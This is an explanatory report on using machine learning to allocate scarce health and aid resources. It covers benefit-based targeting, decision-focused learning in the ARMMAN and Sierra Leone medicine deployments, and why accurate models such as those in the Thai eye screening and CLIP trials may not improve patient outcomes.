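To decide which half to help, a planner has to judge how much more a dollar matters to a poorer household. Haushofer and colleagues expressed this judgement as the sure sum a planner would accept in place of an even chance of $100 or nothing. A planner who values every dollar equally would accept $50, and one who cares more about the poor would accept less. Helping only the most deprived half became better than helping only the half that gained most once this sum fell to about $36 to $38, depending on the outcome.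 Even a planner who would accept $33 would ideally give 41% to 64% of the transfers to households outside the most deprived half. In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

These results are for cash transfers, not health care, and they depended on the outcome measured and the statistical method. On an index of food security, based on questions about things like skipped meals, the most deprived half of households gained as much as the other half. When the researchers instead measured the total value of the food each household ate, helping the most deprived again conflicted with maximizing total gains. The households selected by ordinary linear regression gained less than half of what it predicted, and many of them were very poor. A planner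 relying on it would have believed that helping the poorest reduced total gains only slightly.

Haushofer and colleagues also warn that ranking by benefit could deepen inequality. Households headed by widows gained less from the cash, and groups that face discrimination may often be less able to use help. The same could happen in a clinic, where a patient who lives a day's walk away may benefit little from a prescription because she cannot come back for more tablets. Ranking by benefit would pass her over, even though her low benefit reflects how the programme delivers care. Inoue suggests identifying such patients and offering them an alternative that would work, which is sensible if the programme has one.

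The clinics in Washington State used a compromise that other programmes could copy. They first restricted help to the 30% of patients at highest risk, then ranked those patients by benefit. This makes eligibility depend on need, and it avoids giving visits to needy patients who would not benefit from them. It would still miss patients like those in the Oregon subgroup if their predicted risk was low.

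### Better predictions or more places

In the invented example, ten visits avert at most two bad outcomes, even with a perfect ranking by benefit. If group B has 200 patients, 190 of them receive no visit. Once the ranking is perfect, the only way to do more good is to make more visits or more effective ones.

Perdomo compares the two investments with the prediction-access ratio, which is the gain from slightly more capacity divided by the gain from slightly better prediction. When benefits follow a bell curve, the ratio is approximately

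γ / α

where α is the share of people the programme can help and γ² is the share of the variation in benefit that the model explains. If a model explains 4% of the variation, γ is 0.2. If the programme can help 2% of patients, the ratio is 10. A small increase in α is then worth ten times as much as an equal increase in γ, so capacity is the better investment unless it costs more than ten times as much.

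This is compatible with Ferzana's finding that good allocation matters more when places are scarcer. With few places, a better ranking can multiply the benefit of each place, but the total benefit stays small, and an extra place adds to it directly. The formula applies only when the model predicts benefit, so it does not justify ranking patients by another quantity, such as risk. In the example, a programme that ranked patients by risk would need 40 visits in group A to do as much good as ten in group B.

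Prediction has a different value when the aim is to find the worst-off. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) gives a formula for the share of the worst-off that a programme finds. The table applies it to a population in which 20% of people count as worst-off.

| Capacity, as a share of the population | Variation the model explains | Share of the worst-off found |
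|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 20% |
| 25% | None | 25% |
| 20% | 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 20% | 41% |
| 20% | 25% | 44% |
| 25% | 20% | 48% |

If a programme has no model, introducing even a weak one finds more people who need help than adding five points of capacity. Once the model explains 20% of the variation, which is typical of existing systems, adding five points of capacity finds more people than improving the model by five points. Improving the model becomes the better option again only when it is already close to perfect. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found a similar pattern in records of several hundred thousand German jobseekers. Their measure assumes that checking someone who turns out not to need help does no harm, but in a clinic these checks use staff time.

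The answer also depends on how the planner values helping different people. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) uses survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a cash programme in which assessing a household's poverty cost $13 and each transfer was $100. When the goal was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, a typical programme already had about the right balance between assessments and transfers. When gains to poorer households counted for more, much of the initial budget should have gone to assessing more households.

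They also varied the size of the transfer. When only a small share of households was assessed, as is typical of such programmes, small budgets did more good as larger payments to fewer households, and large budgets did more good as smaller payments to more households. A clinic faces a similar choice between visiting many patients once and visiting a few repeatedly, and ranking patients for a single visit does not determine which is better.

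Perdomo limits the case for expanding capacity to interventions that help most of the people who might receive them, such as vaccines and bed nets. Invasive tests can injure patients or lead to a wrong diagnosis, so doing more of them may harm people who would not have been tested under a better model. The planner also needs to know what capacity costs, which varies widely between health systems. Where trained nurses are out of work, as in much of Africa, the cost of another ten visits may be mainly a nurse's pay and transport.

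## Training a model for the decision it serves

A programme that ranks patients by benefit relies on predictions, and when records are few, many predictions will be wrong. Only some of these errors change who gets help. Two-stage learning, the usual method, trains the model to be accurate without distinguishing these errors from the rest. Decision-focused learning instead trains the model on the quality of the decisions its predictions lead to.

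### Two ways to train a model

Suppose a nurse can visit one of three villages tomorrow and wants to reach as many patients as possible before they miss a dose. Two models predict how many she would reach in each village.

| | Village A | Village B | Village C | Average squared error | Village chosen | Patients reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 4 | 3 | 0 | | | |
| Model 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.42 | B | 3 |
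| Model 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | A | 4 |

Model 1 is much more accurate, but following its predictions sends the nurse to the wrong village. Two-stage learning would favour model 1, and decision-focused learning would favour model 2.

Two-stage learning first fits the model's weights to the recorded labels and uses the planning rule only after training is over.

Decision-focused learning puts the planning rule inside the training loop:

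1. The model makes predictions using its current weights.
2. The planning rule turns the predictions into a plan, such as a list of villages to visit.
3. The computer uses past records to estimate how well that plan would have worked.
4. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the result, and adjusts the weights to improve it.

The fourth step uses the chain rule from calculus:

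d(quality)/d(weights) = d(quality)/d(plan) × d(plan)/d(predictions) × d(predictions)/d(weights)

The middle factor makes training difficult. If model 1's prediction for village B falls from 3.5 to 3.4, the nurse still goes to B. Because the plan has not changed, the factor is zero and does not indicate which way to adjust the weights. Once the prediction falls below 3, the plan suddenly switches to A.

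The usual solution is to smooth the choice during training. Each village gets a share of the visit that rises gradually with its predicted value. Under one common formula, model 1 would give A 37% of the visit and B 61%, for an average of 3.32 patients reached. Lowering the prediction for B to 3.4 raises the average to 3.33, so the training procedure will now lower that prediction further.

If a model predicted everything perfectly, both methods would produce the same plan. Decision-focused learning helps only when the model has to make errors somewhere, because it is too simple or has too few records to learn from.

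### Visiting plans in Mumbai

Killian and colleagues compared the two methods on the 99DOTS tuberculosis records, using their LEAP network. They imagined a health worker who looks after 100 patients in different parts of the city. Each day the worker can go to one place and see any of the patients there, but a second trip to the same place in a week earns nothing extra. A visit counts as successful if it reaches a patient on or before the first day that week on which the patient would have missed a dose. The best plan is the one that will

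maximise Σ xᵢₜ × vᵢₜ

Here xᵢₜ is 1 if the worker goes to place i on day t and 0 if not, and vᵢₜ is the number of successful visits possible there that day. The worker does not know the values of vᵢₜ at the start of the week, so the model has to predict them.

The researchers trained one version of LEAP with cross-entropy and another on the quality of the plan. The decision-focused version led to about 15% more successful visits, but its AUC was lower than that of the cross-entropy version and even lower than that of counting each patient's missed calls. The correlation between each version's predictions and the true value of each place helps explain why (1 would be a perfect correlation, and 0 would mean no relationship).

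| Places compared | Two-stage | Decision-focused |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.519 | 0.463 |
| Those with a true value above 1 | 0.409 | 0.504 |

The worker can make at most seven trips a week, so a good plan depends on telling the best places from the fairly good ones. The decision-focused version did this better but was worse at ranking places where there was little to gain. Its AUC fell because AUC doesn't give extra weight to the places that matter.

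Like LEAP's earlier results, the 15% figure comes from past data. It is based on visits that would have come in time, not doses saved, and it counts missed calls as missed doses.

### Restless bandits

In the Mumbai problem, the worker makes one plan for one week, but the Indian non-profit ARMMAN has to decide again every week whom to call. It sends automated voice messages about pregnancy and infant care to women's phones, and about 22% of the women drop out within three months. Health workers can telephone only a small share of the women each week to encourage them or sort out problems.

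Researchers treat the choice of which women to call as a restless bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with few coins has to choose which of many machines to play, and the machines are "restless" if they change even when nobody plays them. Here each woman corresponds to a machine and each telephone call to a coin.

In ARMMAN's version, a woman is "engaging" in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The model needs four probabilities that each woman will engage next week, one for each combination of whether she engaged this week and whether she gets a call.

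The call that adds the most listening next week can add less in the long run than a different call would. Suppose one woman is still listening, but has a 30% chance of stopping each week and will never come back once she stops. Another listens in 60% of weeks, whatever she did the week before. A call guarantees that either of them will listen next week. Calling the second woman does more for next week, since it raises her chance of listening by 40 percentage points rather than 30. But if the first woman listens next week, she will listen for an average of 3.3 weeks, counting that one, without any more calls. Calling her therefore adds 0.3 × 3.3, or about one week of listening, while calling the second woman adds only 0.4 of a week.

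Finding the best plan for everyone at once is practically impossible, because the number of combinations doubles with each additional woman. The usual shortcut is the Whittle index, which gives each woman a score based on a hypothetical bonus that the planner earns for every week in which nobody calls her. Her score is the smallest bonus that would make leaving her alone as good as calling her, so it is higher when a call would achieve more. Each week, staff call the women with the highest scores. This does not guarantee the best plan but usually comes close.

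### The first trial of ARMMAN's calls

Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested this approach with 23,003 women. They had first tried predicting who would drop out, but their predictions flagged too many women and did not help staff decide whom to call each week.

Their model used two-stage learning. Few women had received a call, so any one woman's records gave little evidence of what a call would do. The researchers sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 groups with similar listening patterns and estimated the four probabilities for each group. A second model then used new women's registration details, such as age, education and income, to assign each of them to a group.

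The women were divided at random into three groups of about 7,668. One group got no extra calls. In the other two, staff called an average of 225 women a week for seven weeks, choosing them in order of enrolment in one group and by Whittle index in the other. The staff did not know which group a woman belonged to.

The main measure was the number of engagement drops. Each week, the researchers counted how many fewer women were engaging than at the start, then added up the weekly counts. A woman who stopped listening for three weeks therefore counted three times. The group without extra calls had 1,944 drops. Calling women in order of enrolment prevented 101 drops (5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance, and calling by Whittle index prevented 622 (32%).

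In the first week, every call in the Whittle group went to a woman who was not engaging, compared with 64% of calls in the other group. By week seven, 31% of those women were engaging again, compared with 14% in the other group. Some of them might have re-engaged without a call, since the model chose women who seemed likely to respond. Comparing the whole groups avoids this problem because women were assigned to them at random.

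The size of the effect is very uncertain. The p-value of 0.044 implies that the true reduction could be anywhere from about 1% to 63%. The difference between the two calling methods had a p-value of 0.098, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Decision-focused learning in the second trial

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, then worked out how to train the model on the calls themselves. The chain now has four links:

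d(listening)/d(weights) = d(listening)/d(calls) × d(calls)/d(index) × d(index)/d(probabilities) × d(probabilities)/d(weights)

From right to left, a change in the weights changes the predicted probabilities, which change the Whittle indices, which change who gets a call, which changes how much women listen. The researchers smoothed the choice of calls in much the same way as in the village example. They showed that each index is the solution to a set of linear equations containing the probabilities, so a computer can calculate how quickly the index changes as the probabilities change. They estimated listening from past records, using a method described in the section on validating impact metrics.

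They tested this on records from the women whom staff had called in order of enrolment. With 18 calls a week among about 640 women, two-stage learning and random calling each led to an estimated 15 additional messages heard over seven weeks. Decision-focused learning led to about 50, although its predictions fitted the data slightly less well. It also chose fewer women who had already given birth (2.8% against 13%). Its advantage was larger when both methods had fewer past records, probably because the predictions then contained more errors.

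A second trial compared the two methods in practice. It randomly split 9,000 women into three equal groups for six weeks of calls, according to *Decisions and Deployment*, a review of the five-year project (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026).

| Trial | Women per group | Calls per group each week | Method | Drops prevented | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | about 7,668 | 225 | Order of enrolment | 101 | 5% |
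| First | about 7,668 | 225 | Two-stage | 622 | 32% |
| Second | 3,000 | 300 | Two-stage | 181 | 10% |
| Second | 3,000 | 300 | Decision-focused | 560 | 31% |

In the second trial, decision-focused learning prevented about three times as many drops as two-stage learning. Its 31% result was similar to the 32% for two-stage learning in the first trial, but staff called 3% of the group each week in the first trial and 10% in the second. Comparing only these two results would wrongly suggest that the new method added nothing.

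The two trials are not directly comparable because they involved different women at different times. Their two-stage models may also have differed, since the first relied on 40 groups of women and the review describes a neural network. Chance could explain much of the remaining difference between the trials' results, given the wide range of plausible effects in the first. The fair comparison is within the second trial, and it favours decision-focused learning, but the review gives no margin of error for it. If the women's listening varied about as much as in the first trial, a gap of this size would be near the limit of what chance could produce.

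Verma and colleagues report that the resulting system, SAHELI, went into regular use in April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers. Engagement is a stand-in outcome, because a woman can hear a message about iron tablets without taking the tablets. A later ARMMAN study looked at health behaviour.

### Dividing medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone provides free care and medicines to pregnant women and children under five, but 717 women die for every 100,000 live births, one of the highest rates in the world. Most of the free medicines come from donors, and the National Medical Supplies Agency sends them out once a quarter. According to agency officials, about 42% of health facilities' requests went unmet.

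Part of the problem was how the agency divided its stock. Suppose it has 150 packets of a medicine for two clinics, one needing 100 and the other 50. If each gets 75, the first turns patients away while the second has 25 left over, although there was enough for everyone. Something like this happened in Tonkolili district in early 2022, when 10% of the facilities that had run out before were still short and 22% of those with stock had too much.

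Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, describe a system they built with the government to improve the division. It predicts each facility's demand for each product and then chooses the amounts to send so as to

minimise Σ average of max(demandₙ − stockₙ − amount sentₙ, 0)

over all facilities n, without sending more than the agency has. The term inside the sum is unmet demand, the number of units that patients need but the facility can't supply. The average is over many possible levels of demand, since nobody knows the exact level in advance.

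Predicting demand is the hard part. Digital records went back only to January 2020, so when the first allocation was due, each facility had at most 37 monthly figures for each product, and many were missing or unreliable. The agency's spreadsheet used the average of the previous three months, which misses seasonal changes such as a rise in malaria. The new system deals with the shortage of data in three ways.

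The researchers trained one model for all medicines and another for all medical supplies, using records from every facility. If demand for malaria medicine rises at several well-documented rural clinics in the rainy season, the medicine model can predict the same rise at a clinic with few records. Each model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

**Population-based estimates.** Clinics with poor records tend to be in poorer areas, where demand may follow a different pattern. There is also a subtler problem: when a clinic runs out of a medicine, its records show what it handed out and not what patients needed. The researchers left those months out of the training data, but that removes the most information from the clinics with the most shortages. So they added a simple estimate for every facility:

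demand = people in the area × share who are women or young children × usual demand per person

The researchers estimated the area each facility serves from travel times and from satellite images showing where people probably live. They added these estimates to the training data as if they were extra records. The estimates keep predictions close to what the population would suggest where real records are scarce, and make little difference where they are plentiful.

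**Extra weight on likely shortages.** An error about a facility with plenty of stock rarely affects patients, but an error about one that is about to run out often does. The researchers first trained an ordinary model and used it to draw up an allocation. They then trained the model again with a new loss:

loss = Σ (qₙ + c) × (predicted demandₙ − recorded demandₙ)²

Here qₙ is 1 if the first allocation would leave facility n short and 0 otherwise, and the constant c ensures that the other facilities still count. The formula comes from a rough calculation of how much unmet demand changes when a prediction changes. It takes several shortcuts, but it avoids passing gradients through the whole allocation problem, and it works with a random forest, which is poorly suited to gradient-based training.

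Before using the system, Chung and colleagues compared it with other methods on past data, assuming that supplies were low.

| Compared with | Reduction in unmet demand |
|---|---|
| The same system without the extra weight on shortages | 5% |
| Dividing stock by population | 27% |
| Predicting from the last three months' average | 88% |
| The agency's spreadsheet | 98% |

Most of the improvement came from better predictions, and the decision-focused part added only 5%. The forecast that the system would remove 98% of unmet demand is also hard to believe. If 42% of demand had really gone unmet, a reduction that large would have raised the amount of medicine reaching patients by about 70%, but the actual rise was much smaller.

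### The test in five districts

In May 2023, the government used the system for 5 of the country's 16 districts, chosen at random. The analysis covered 312 facilities in those districts and 746 in the other 11. It compared the change in consumption (the amount handed out to patients) in the 5 districts with the change at the other facilities, weighted so that their earlier trend matched. Consumption in the 5 districts was 19% higher than this comparison predicted, with an uncertainty range of about 4% to 34%.

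Other methods gave similar estimates. The figure was 21% in a simpler comparison, 21% among facilities within 15 km of a district border, and between 15% and 27% depending on how the researchers filled in missing records. Local officials could overrule the system but mostly followed it. There are still three reasons for caution.

The first is that unmet demand is invisible, because nobody records the patients who leave without medicine. The researchers therefore measured consumption, reasoning that

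demand = consumption + unmet demand

If 100 patients need a medicine and 60 get it, a 19% rise in consumption means that about 71 get it, and the number who go without falls from 40 to 29. This calculation assumes that demand stays the same and that facilities don't give medicine to people who don't need it. The researchers found no statistically clear signs that staff handed out more when stocks were high or held back when they were low. Adjusting for the small effects they did estimate lowered the rise to 16%. Demand could also have grown if people heard that the clinic had medicine again and came back. That would still be good for patients, but unmet demand would have fallen by less than consumption rose.

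The measure also averages across products. After adjusting for how much each product's consumption usually varies, it gives plastic envelopes for tablets the same weight as oxytocin, which helps stop bleeding after birth.

The small number of districts is a more serious problem. The 19% rise comes from more than a thousand facilities, but districts, not facilities, were selected at random. An outbreak or a late delivery can affect every clinic in a district at once, so the real margin of error is probably wider than the one above. There are 4,368 ways to choose 5 districts out of 16, and repeating the analysis for many of them would show how often a 19% rise appears where there was no new system. Comparing neighbouring clinics across district borders helps because they often face the same outbreaks, but they still depend on different district offices.

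The third concern is how the government divided the stock. It first set aside supplies for the 11 comparison districts using the old method, then gave the rest to the 5 chosen districts. This kept the new system from taking medicine away from the comparison districts. But if the remainder was larger than the 5 districts' usual share, their consumption would have risen however the government divided it among them. Comparing the amount each group received with earlier quarters would test this directly.

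One of the other analyses compared the products that the system allocated with about 25 others that the agency still allocated the old way. It also included the following quarter, when the whole country used the system and no district depended on leftovers. The rise was 18%, which makes it less likely that leftover stock explains the whole result, although donors may still have sent more of some products than of others.

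These tests all evaluated the whole system, and none compared it in the field with a version that lacked the extra weight on shortages. They are therefore good evidence for using better predictions to allocate medicines, but weak evidence for decision-focused learning in particular.

### Who gained, and what it cost

Consumption rose by 36% at hospitals and larger health centres. At smaller posts it rose by 10%, which could be chance. It rose by 32% at facilities that had run out of an item in the past.

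The agency wanted to give priority to larger facilities. In Springer Nature Communities' *Deploying Decision-Aware Machine Learning for Real-World Health Systems*, one of the researchers recalls wondering whether rural clinics should come first instead. Visits to the country suggested that the agency was right, because small clinics were often closed and patients travelled to larger ones when they urgently needed care. This reasoning is sensible but could become self-fulfilling. If a small clinic seldom has medicine, people stop going there, its recorded demand falls, and it gets even less. The population-based estimates should limit this, since they do not depend on how many people visited each clinic.

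The number of times facilities ran out of a product fell by 4.6%, which was not statistically significant. Chung and colleagues argue that this count would have been a bad target. The easiest way to reduce it is to send nothing to a few busy hospitals and keep every small clinic full, which would leave many more patients without medicine.

The system runs on a server that costs $30 a month, and the agency needed no extra staff. The researchers estimate that each additional year of healthy life costs $5.24. That figure leaves out the cost of developing the system and training people to use it, and it assumes that each extra unit of medicine brings its full expected benefit. But even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be about $524 per year of healthy life, far below the $50,000 to $100,000 that the researchers give as the usual limit.

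The government extended the system nationwide in the third quarter of 2023, and it now covers an estimated two million women and children. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reports that the system handles more than 70 products and that the government owns it. Officials had worried that the system would replace them or leave them to take the blame if something went wrong, so the team copied the old spreadsheet's layout and left the final decision to the officials. No allocation took place in the last quarter of 2023 because donors had not sent enough supplies.

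### Choosing a model by a clinical metric

Developers can get some of the same benefit without changing how they train. Training produces many candidate models, because developers try different settings and can stop at different points. They usually keep the model with the lowest loss on data held back from training. But choosing between models doesn't require gradients, so they can use any metric, including one that would be hard to train on.

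In *Beyond validation loss*, Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues (2026) tested this in two projects. The first was a device that finds *Loa loa*, a parasitic worm, by filming its movement in fresh blood. If the blood has clotted, the worms can't move and the device may wrongly report that the patient has none, so the researchers needed a model to recognise clotted samples. The model scored seven images per patient and combined the scores into one answer.

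One search for the best settings used AUC over images, and another used AUC over patients. The search by patient gave much better results for patients. Among the models tried in the search by image, the two scores were not correlated, so a developer who kept improving the image score would have had no reason to expect the patient score to improve.

The other project was a model that detects twins from ultrasound videos recorded without a trained sonographer, and it needed a specificity of at least 90%. The usual loss was lowest after 22 rounds of training, and ordinary AUC stopped improving after about 20. But sensitivity at 90% specificity kept rising until round 29, and the AUC restricted to specificities above 90% rose until round 39. Stopping at round 22 would have produced a model that detected fewer twins at the required specificity.

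With longer training, the models separated twins from single babies better overall, partly by giving very low scores to twins in about the first 80 days of pregnancy, who are hard to detect. If many women come for a scan that early, the overall improvement might not justify missing more of these twins, and the metric would not show this.

The gains are also somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers compared the models on the same data that they had used to choose between them.

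Delahunt and colleagues prefer to train models in the ordinary way and use the clinical metric to choose between them, rather than train directly on results for patients. There are usually far fewer patients than images or cells, so a loss based on patients would change in large jumps, and recognising a parasite is easier to learn than recognising an infected person. Their approach is probably the best place for a small team to start, since it takes only some extra code.

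### When the objective is wrong

Decision-focused learning makes the choice of objective more important. A two-stage model trained to predict who will listen to messages can still be useful if staff later decide that some women should have priority. However, training a model to maximise total listening already reduces its accuracy about some women in order to increase that total.

*IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) reports that many of ARMMAN's calls were going to women with low risk scores, who had other sources of help and gained little from the calls. The organisation bases the score on low education, low income and not owning a phone, and has found it closely related to health outcomes. An objective that counts weeks of listening gives a week the same value whether or not the woman has another source of advice.

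Giving more credit for high-risk women can still produce a bad allocation if the amounts are chosen by hand. In a simulation, hand-picked amounts left 388 of 597 high-risk women with no chance of a call. Inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from the kind of allocation staff want and works backwards to an objective that would produce it, left only 7 with no chance. This method still relies on staff to know what a good allocation looks like and to check the result.

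### Computing cost and retraining

Decision-focused learning takes more computation than two-stage learning because it solves the planning problem repeatedly during training. For restless bandits, the standard approach multiplies the computation by about five for each additional woman, and in Wang and colleagues' tests the earlier methods failed with only 30. With the Whittle index, computation grows in proportion to the number of women, which made it practical to include hundreds. In Sierra Leone, existing methods were either too slow or did not fit the rest of the system, and the extra weight on likely shortages avoided these problems.

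The other drawback is that a decision-focused model is trained for one decision, with a set capacity and goal, and can be less useful when these change. In the Mumbai example, it was good at finding the best few places for a worker who makes one trip a day. If the city hired five more workers, the plan would also include places with fewer successful visits to make, where the model's predictions were poorer. Those poorer predictions would also affect an estimate of how many patients needed help in total. In either case, the ordinary version of LEAP might be the better choice because it had better correlation overall.

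Retraining solves this if someone is available to do it. The system in Sierra Leone retrains automatically before each quarterly allocation, using the latest records. A clinic cannot count on retraining once the research team that built its model has left, and its capacity may change whenever a nurse resigns or a grant ends. For such a clinic, a two-stage model with a simple planning rule may work better over several years, because staff can change the number of visits in the rule without retraining the model.

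## From a correct output to a better outcome

A well-trained model still cannot treat anyone. Before its output can save a life, the patient has to reach a place that uses the model, the model has to work there, staff have to act on the result, the medicine has to be in stock, and the medicine has to help. Patients drop out at every step, so

lives saved = ill patients × share reached × share detected × share acted on × share with medicine in stock × share saved by treatment

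### Where 1,000 patients go

In a hypothetical district, 1,000 people have a dangerous illness. A programme reaches 600 of them (60%), and its model detects the illness in 540 (90% of those reached). Staff act on 270 of these results (50%), and the medicine is in stock for 189 of those patients (70%). Treatment saves one in ten of the people who get it, so the programme saves 18.9 lives.

| Change | Lives saved |
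|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Detection rises from 90% to 99% | 20.8 |
| Medicine in stock rises from 70% to 90% | 24.3 |
| Patients reached rise from 60% to 80% | 25.2 |
| Results acted on rise from 50% to 70% | 26.5 |

Raising detection from 90% to 99% would remove nine-tenths of the model's misses but save only about two more lives. Raising any share by a tenth of its current value saves a tenth more lives, but no share can exceed 100%. Perfect detection would therefore save only 11% more lives, while the number saved would double if staff acted on every result instead of half of them.

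The model accounts for only part of the 18.9 lives saved, because staff would have recognised some of the patients without it. If they would have recognised 70%, the same programme would have saved 14.7 lives without the model, and the model's impact is the remaining 4.2.

The multiplication also assumes that the supply of medicine grows with the number of patients who need it. If the district has 189 courses of treatment, a model that detects 99% of patients sends 297 people to the pharmacy instead of 270, but only 189 still get the medicine, so the better model saves no more people.

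Each share counts only the patients who got through the earlier steps. Multiplying percentages from separate studies can therefore mislead, for example if staff are most likely to act on severe cases, which the model is also most likely to detect.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness unless someone finds the damage early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the images away, and the results can take ten weeks. Google built a neural network that can read an image in less than ten minutes.

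Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested a deep learning system on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked its results. Specificity was about 95% for both.

The deep learning system was harder to use in a busy clinic. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. They found that the system required better images than the clinics could reliably produce. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with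 rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also needed the internet, and a nurse described a morning when a slow connection limited the clinic to ten patients in two hours.

Rejecting poor images can keep a model's accuracy score high, because a rejected image produces no wrong answer. But if a fifth of patients left without a result and sensitivity was 91% among the rest, the system would detect only about 73% of cases at the first visit. Finding the rest would depend on a second trip, which some patients could not easily make because they had no car or could not take time off work.

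*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), Google's account of the fieldwork, describes a change in procedure that did not require a new model. Specialists began reviewing rejected images together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This saved patients some needless trips but gave the specialists back some of the work the system was supposed to take over. The two studies measured detection and working conditions, so they cannot show how many people kept their sight.

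### Getting patients to a specialist in Rwanda

A quick result may also make patients more likely to follow it up. RAIDERS, a randomised trial at four health facilities in Rwanda in 2021, tested this in people with diabetes. AI screening found that 275 of 823 patients needed a referral. Staff told 136 of them immediately. The other 139 heard three to five days later, after a person graded their images.

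Within 30 days of hearing their result, 51.5% of the first group and 39.6% of the second had gone to the referral service. The AI had flagged everyone in both groups, so differences in its accuracy cannot explain the gap. Giving results earlier brought in 30% more patients, whereas raising a model's detection rate from 90% to 100% could bring in at most 11% more.

The estimate is imprecise. The p-value was 0.048, and the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 24 percentage points. Nearly half of the patients who got their results immediately still did not attend their referral visit. A visit also doesn't guarantee treatment or show that the patient needed it, since some of the AI's positive results may have been wrong. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (2024) describes a larger trial, designed to randomise 2,364 people,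 that addresses this last problem by counting attendance only among those who truly needed a referral.

Across six studies, patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI-assisted screening as after usual care, according to *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (2026). The range of uncertainty was wide (1.18 to 3.03), and results differed greatly between studies. The gains were largest where health services also stopped routine referrals and referred only people with signs of eye disease. Four of the six studies also added measures to encourage patients to attend. The 1.89 figure therefore reflects a redesigned service that includes AI, and AI alone would probably have achieved less.

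### Home visits for pre-eclampsia

The CLIP trials on pre-eclampsia in India, Pakistan and Mozambique recorded how many patients completed each step. Pre-eclampsia is a form of high blood pressure in pregnancy that can damage organs and cause fatal seizures. Community health workers visited pregnant women at home and used a phone app to estimate their risk from measurements and symptoms. The app could recommend tablets for very high blood pressure, an injection of magnesium sulfate to prevent seizures, or a trip to hospital.

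*The Community-Level Interventions for Pre-eclampsia (CLIP) cluster randomised trials* (von Dadelszen, Bhutta and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of all three trials together, covering 69,330 pregnancies. The table follows the pregnancies in the areas that had the programme.

| Step | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies enrolled | 36,008 | |
| At least one visit with the app | 20,819 | 58% of pregnancies |
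| Visits at least every four weeks | 11,095 | 53% of those visited |
| Eligible for blood pressure tablets | 181 | 0.9% of those visited |
| Accepted the tablets | 162 | 90% of those eligible |
| Eligible for the injection | 198 | 1.0% of those visited |
| Accepted the injection | 133 | 67% of those eligible |
| Referred to hospital | 1,255 | 6% of those visited |
| Accepted the referral | 864 | 69% of those referred |

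(The paper gives the last figure as 82%, perhaps because it leaves out women whose answer is missing.)

Health workers using the app measured blood pressure at 99.5% of visits, and most women accepted its recommendations. But the trials found no benefit. Death or serious illness of the mother or baby occurred in 24.4% of pregnancies in the programme areas and 21.9% elsewhere, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.17 (95% interval 0.90 to 1.51).

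The treatments that depended on the app reached too few women to change the overall rate much, which may explain this result. The researchers had judged in advance that a 20% fall in bad outcomes would be clinically relevant, which would have meant about 1,400 fewer among the pregnancies they followed up. The women accepted 1,159 tablets, injections and referrals in total, so the fall would have been smaller than 20% even if every one of these had prevented a bad outcome. The programme could also have helped through its advice and community meetings.

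Shortages also affected which women the app referred. It used systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood pressure numbers, partly to avoid overwhelming the hospitals. But in 62% of the women with high blood pressure, only the diastolic pressure, the lower number, was raised. Referring them might have helped, or it might have filled the hospitals with women at lower risk. Von Dadelszen and colleagues could not follow women after referral, so the evidence doesn't cover the quality of hospital care.

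They argue that the programme needed more health workers. Women with eight or more visits had fewer bad outcomes than women with none (18.6% against 27.2%; adjusted odds ratio 0.88). This comparison is weaker than the randomised one, because a pregnancy that ends early leaves less time for visits. Compared with no visits, stillbirth was much rarer after eight visits but more common after one to three, which is hard to explain by the visits themselves. More staff may well be necessary, since 42% of the women never received a visit, but the trials do not show that more visits would be enough.

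### Alerts and limited places

A patient who follows an alert may compete for an appointment with people whom no model flagged. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models this competition mathematically. It specifies the number of appointments, the probability that an unflagged person asks for one, and a higher probability that a flagged person does. If more people ask than there are appointments, the clinic chooses among them at random. First come, first served often works similarly.

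In their example, 100 people have levels of need spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an algorithm ranks them perfectly. Each unflagged person has a 10% chance of asking for care, and flagging raises it to 60%. If the clinic flags the 40 neediest people, it can expect

40 × 0.6 + 60 × 0.1 = 30 requests

If there are 40 places, ten stay empty, and if there are only ten, 20 people leave without care. The last column below gives the total need of the people served, under the same assumptions.

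| Places | People flagged | Requests | People served | Total need met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 21 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 26 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 7.0 |

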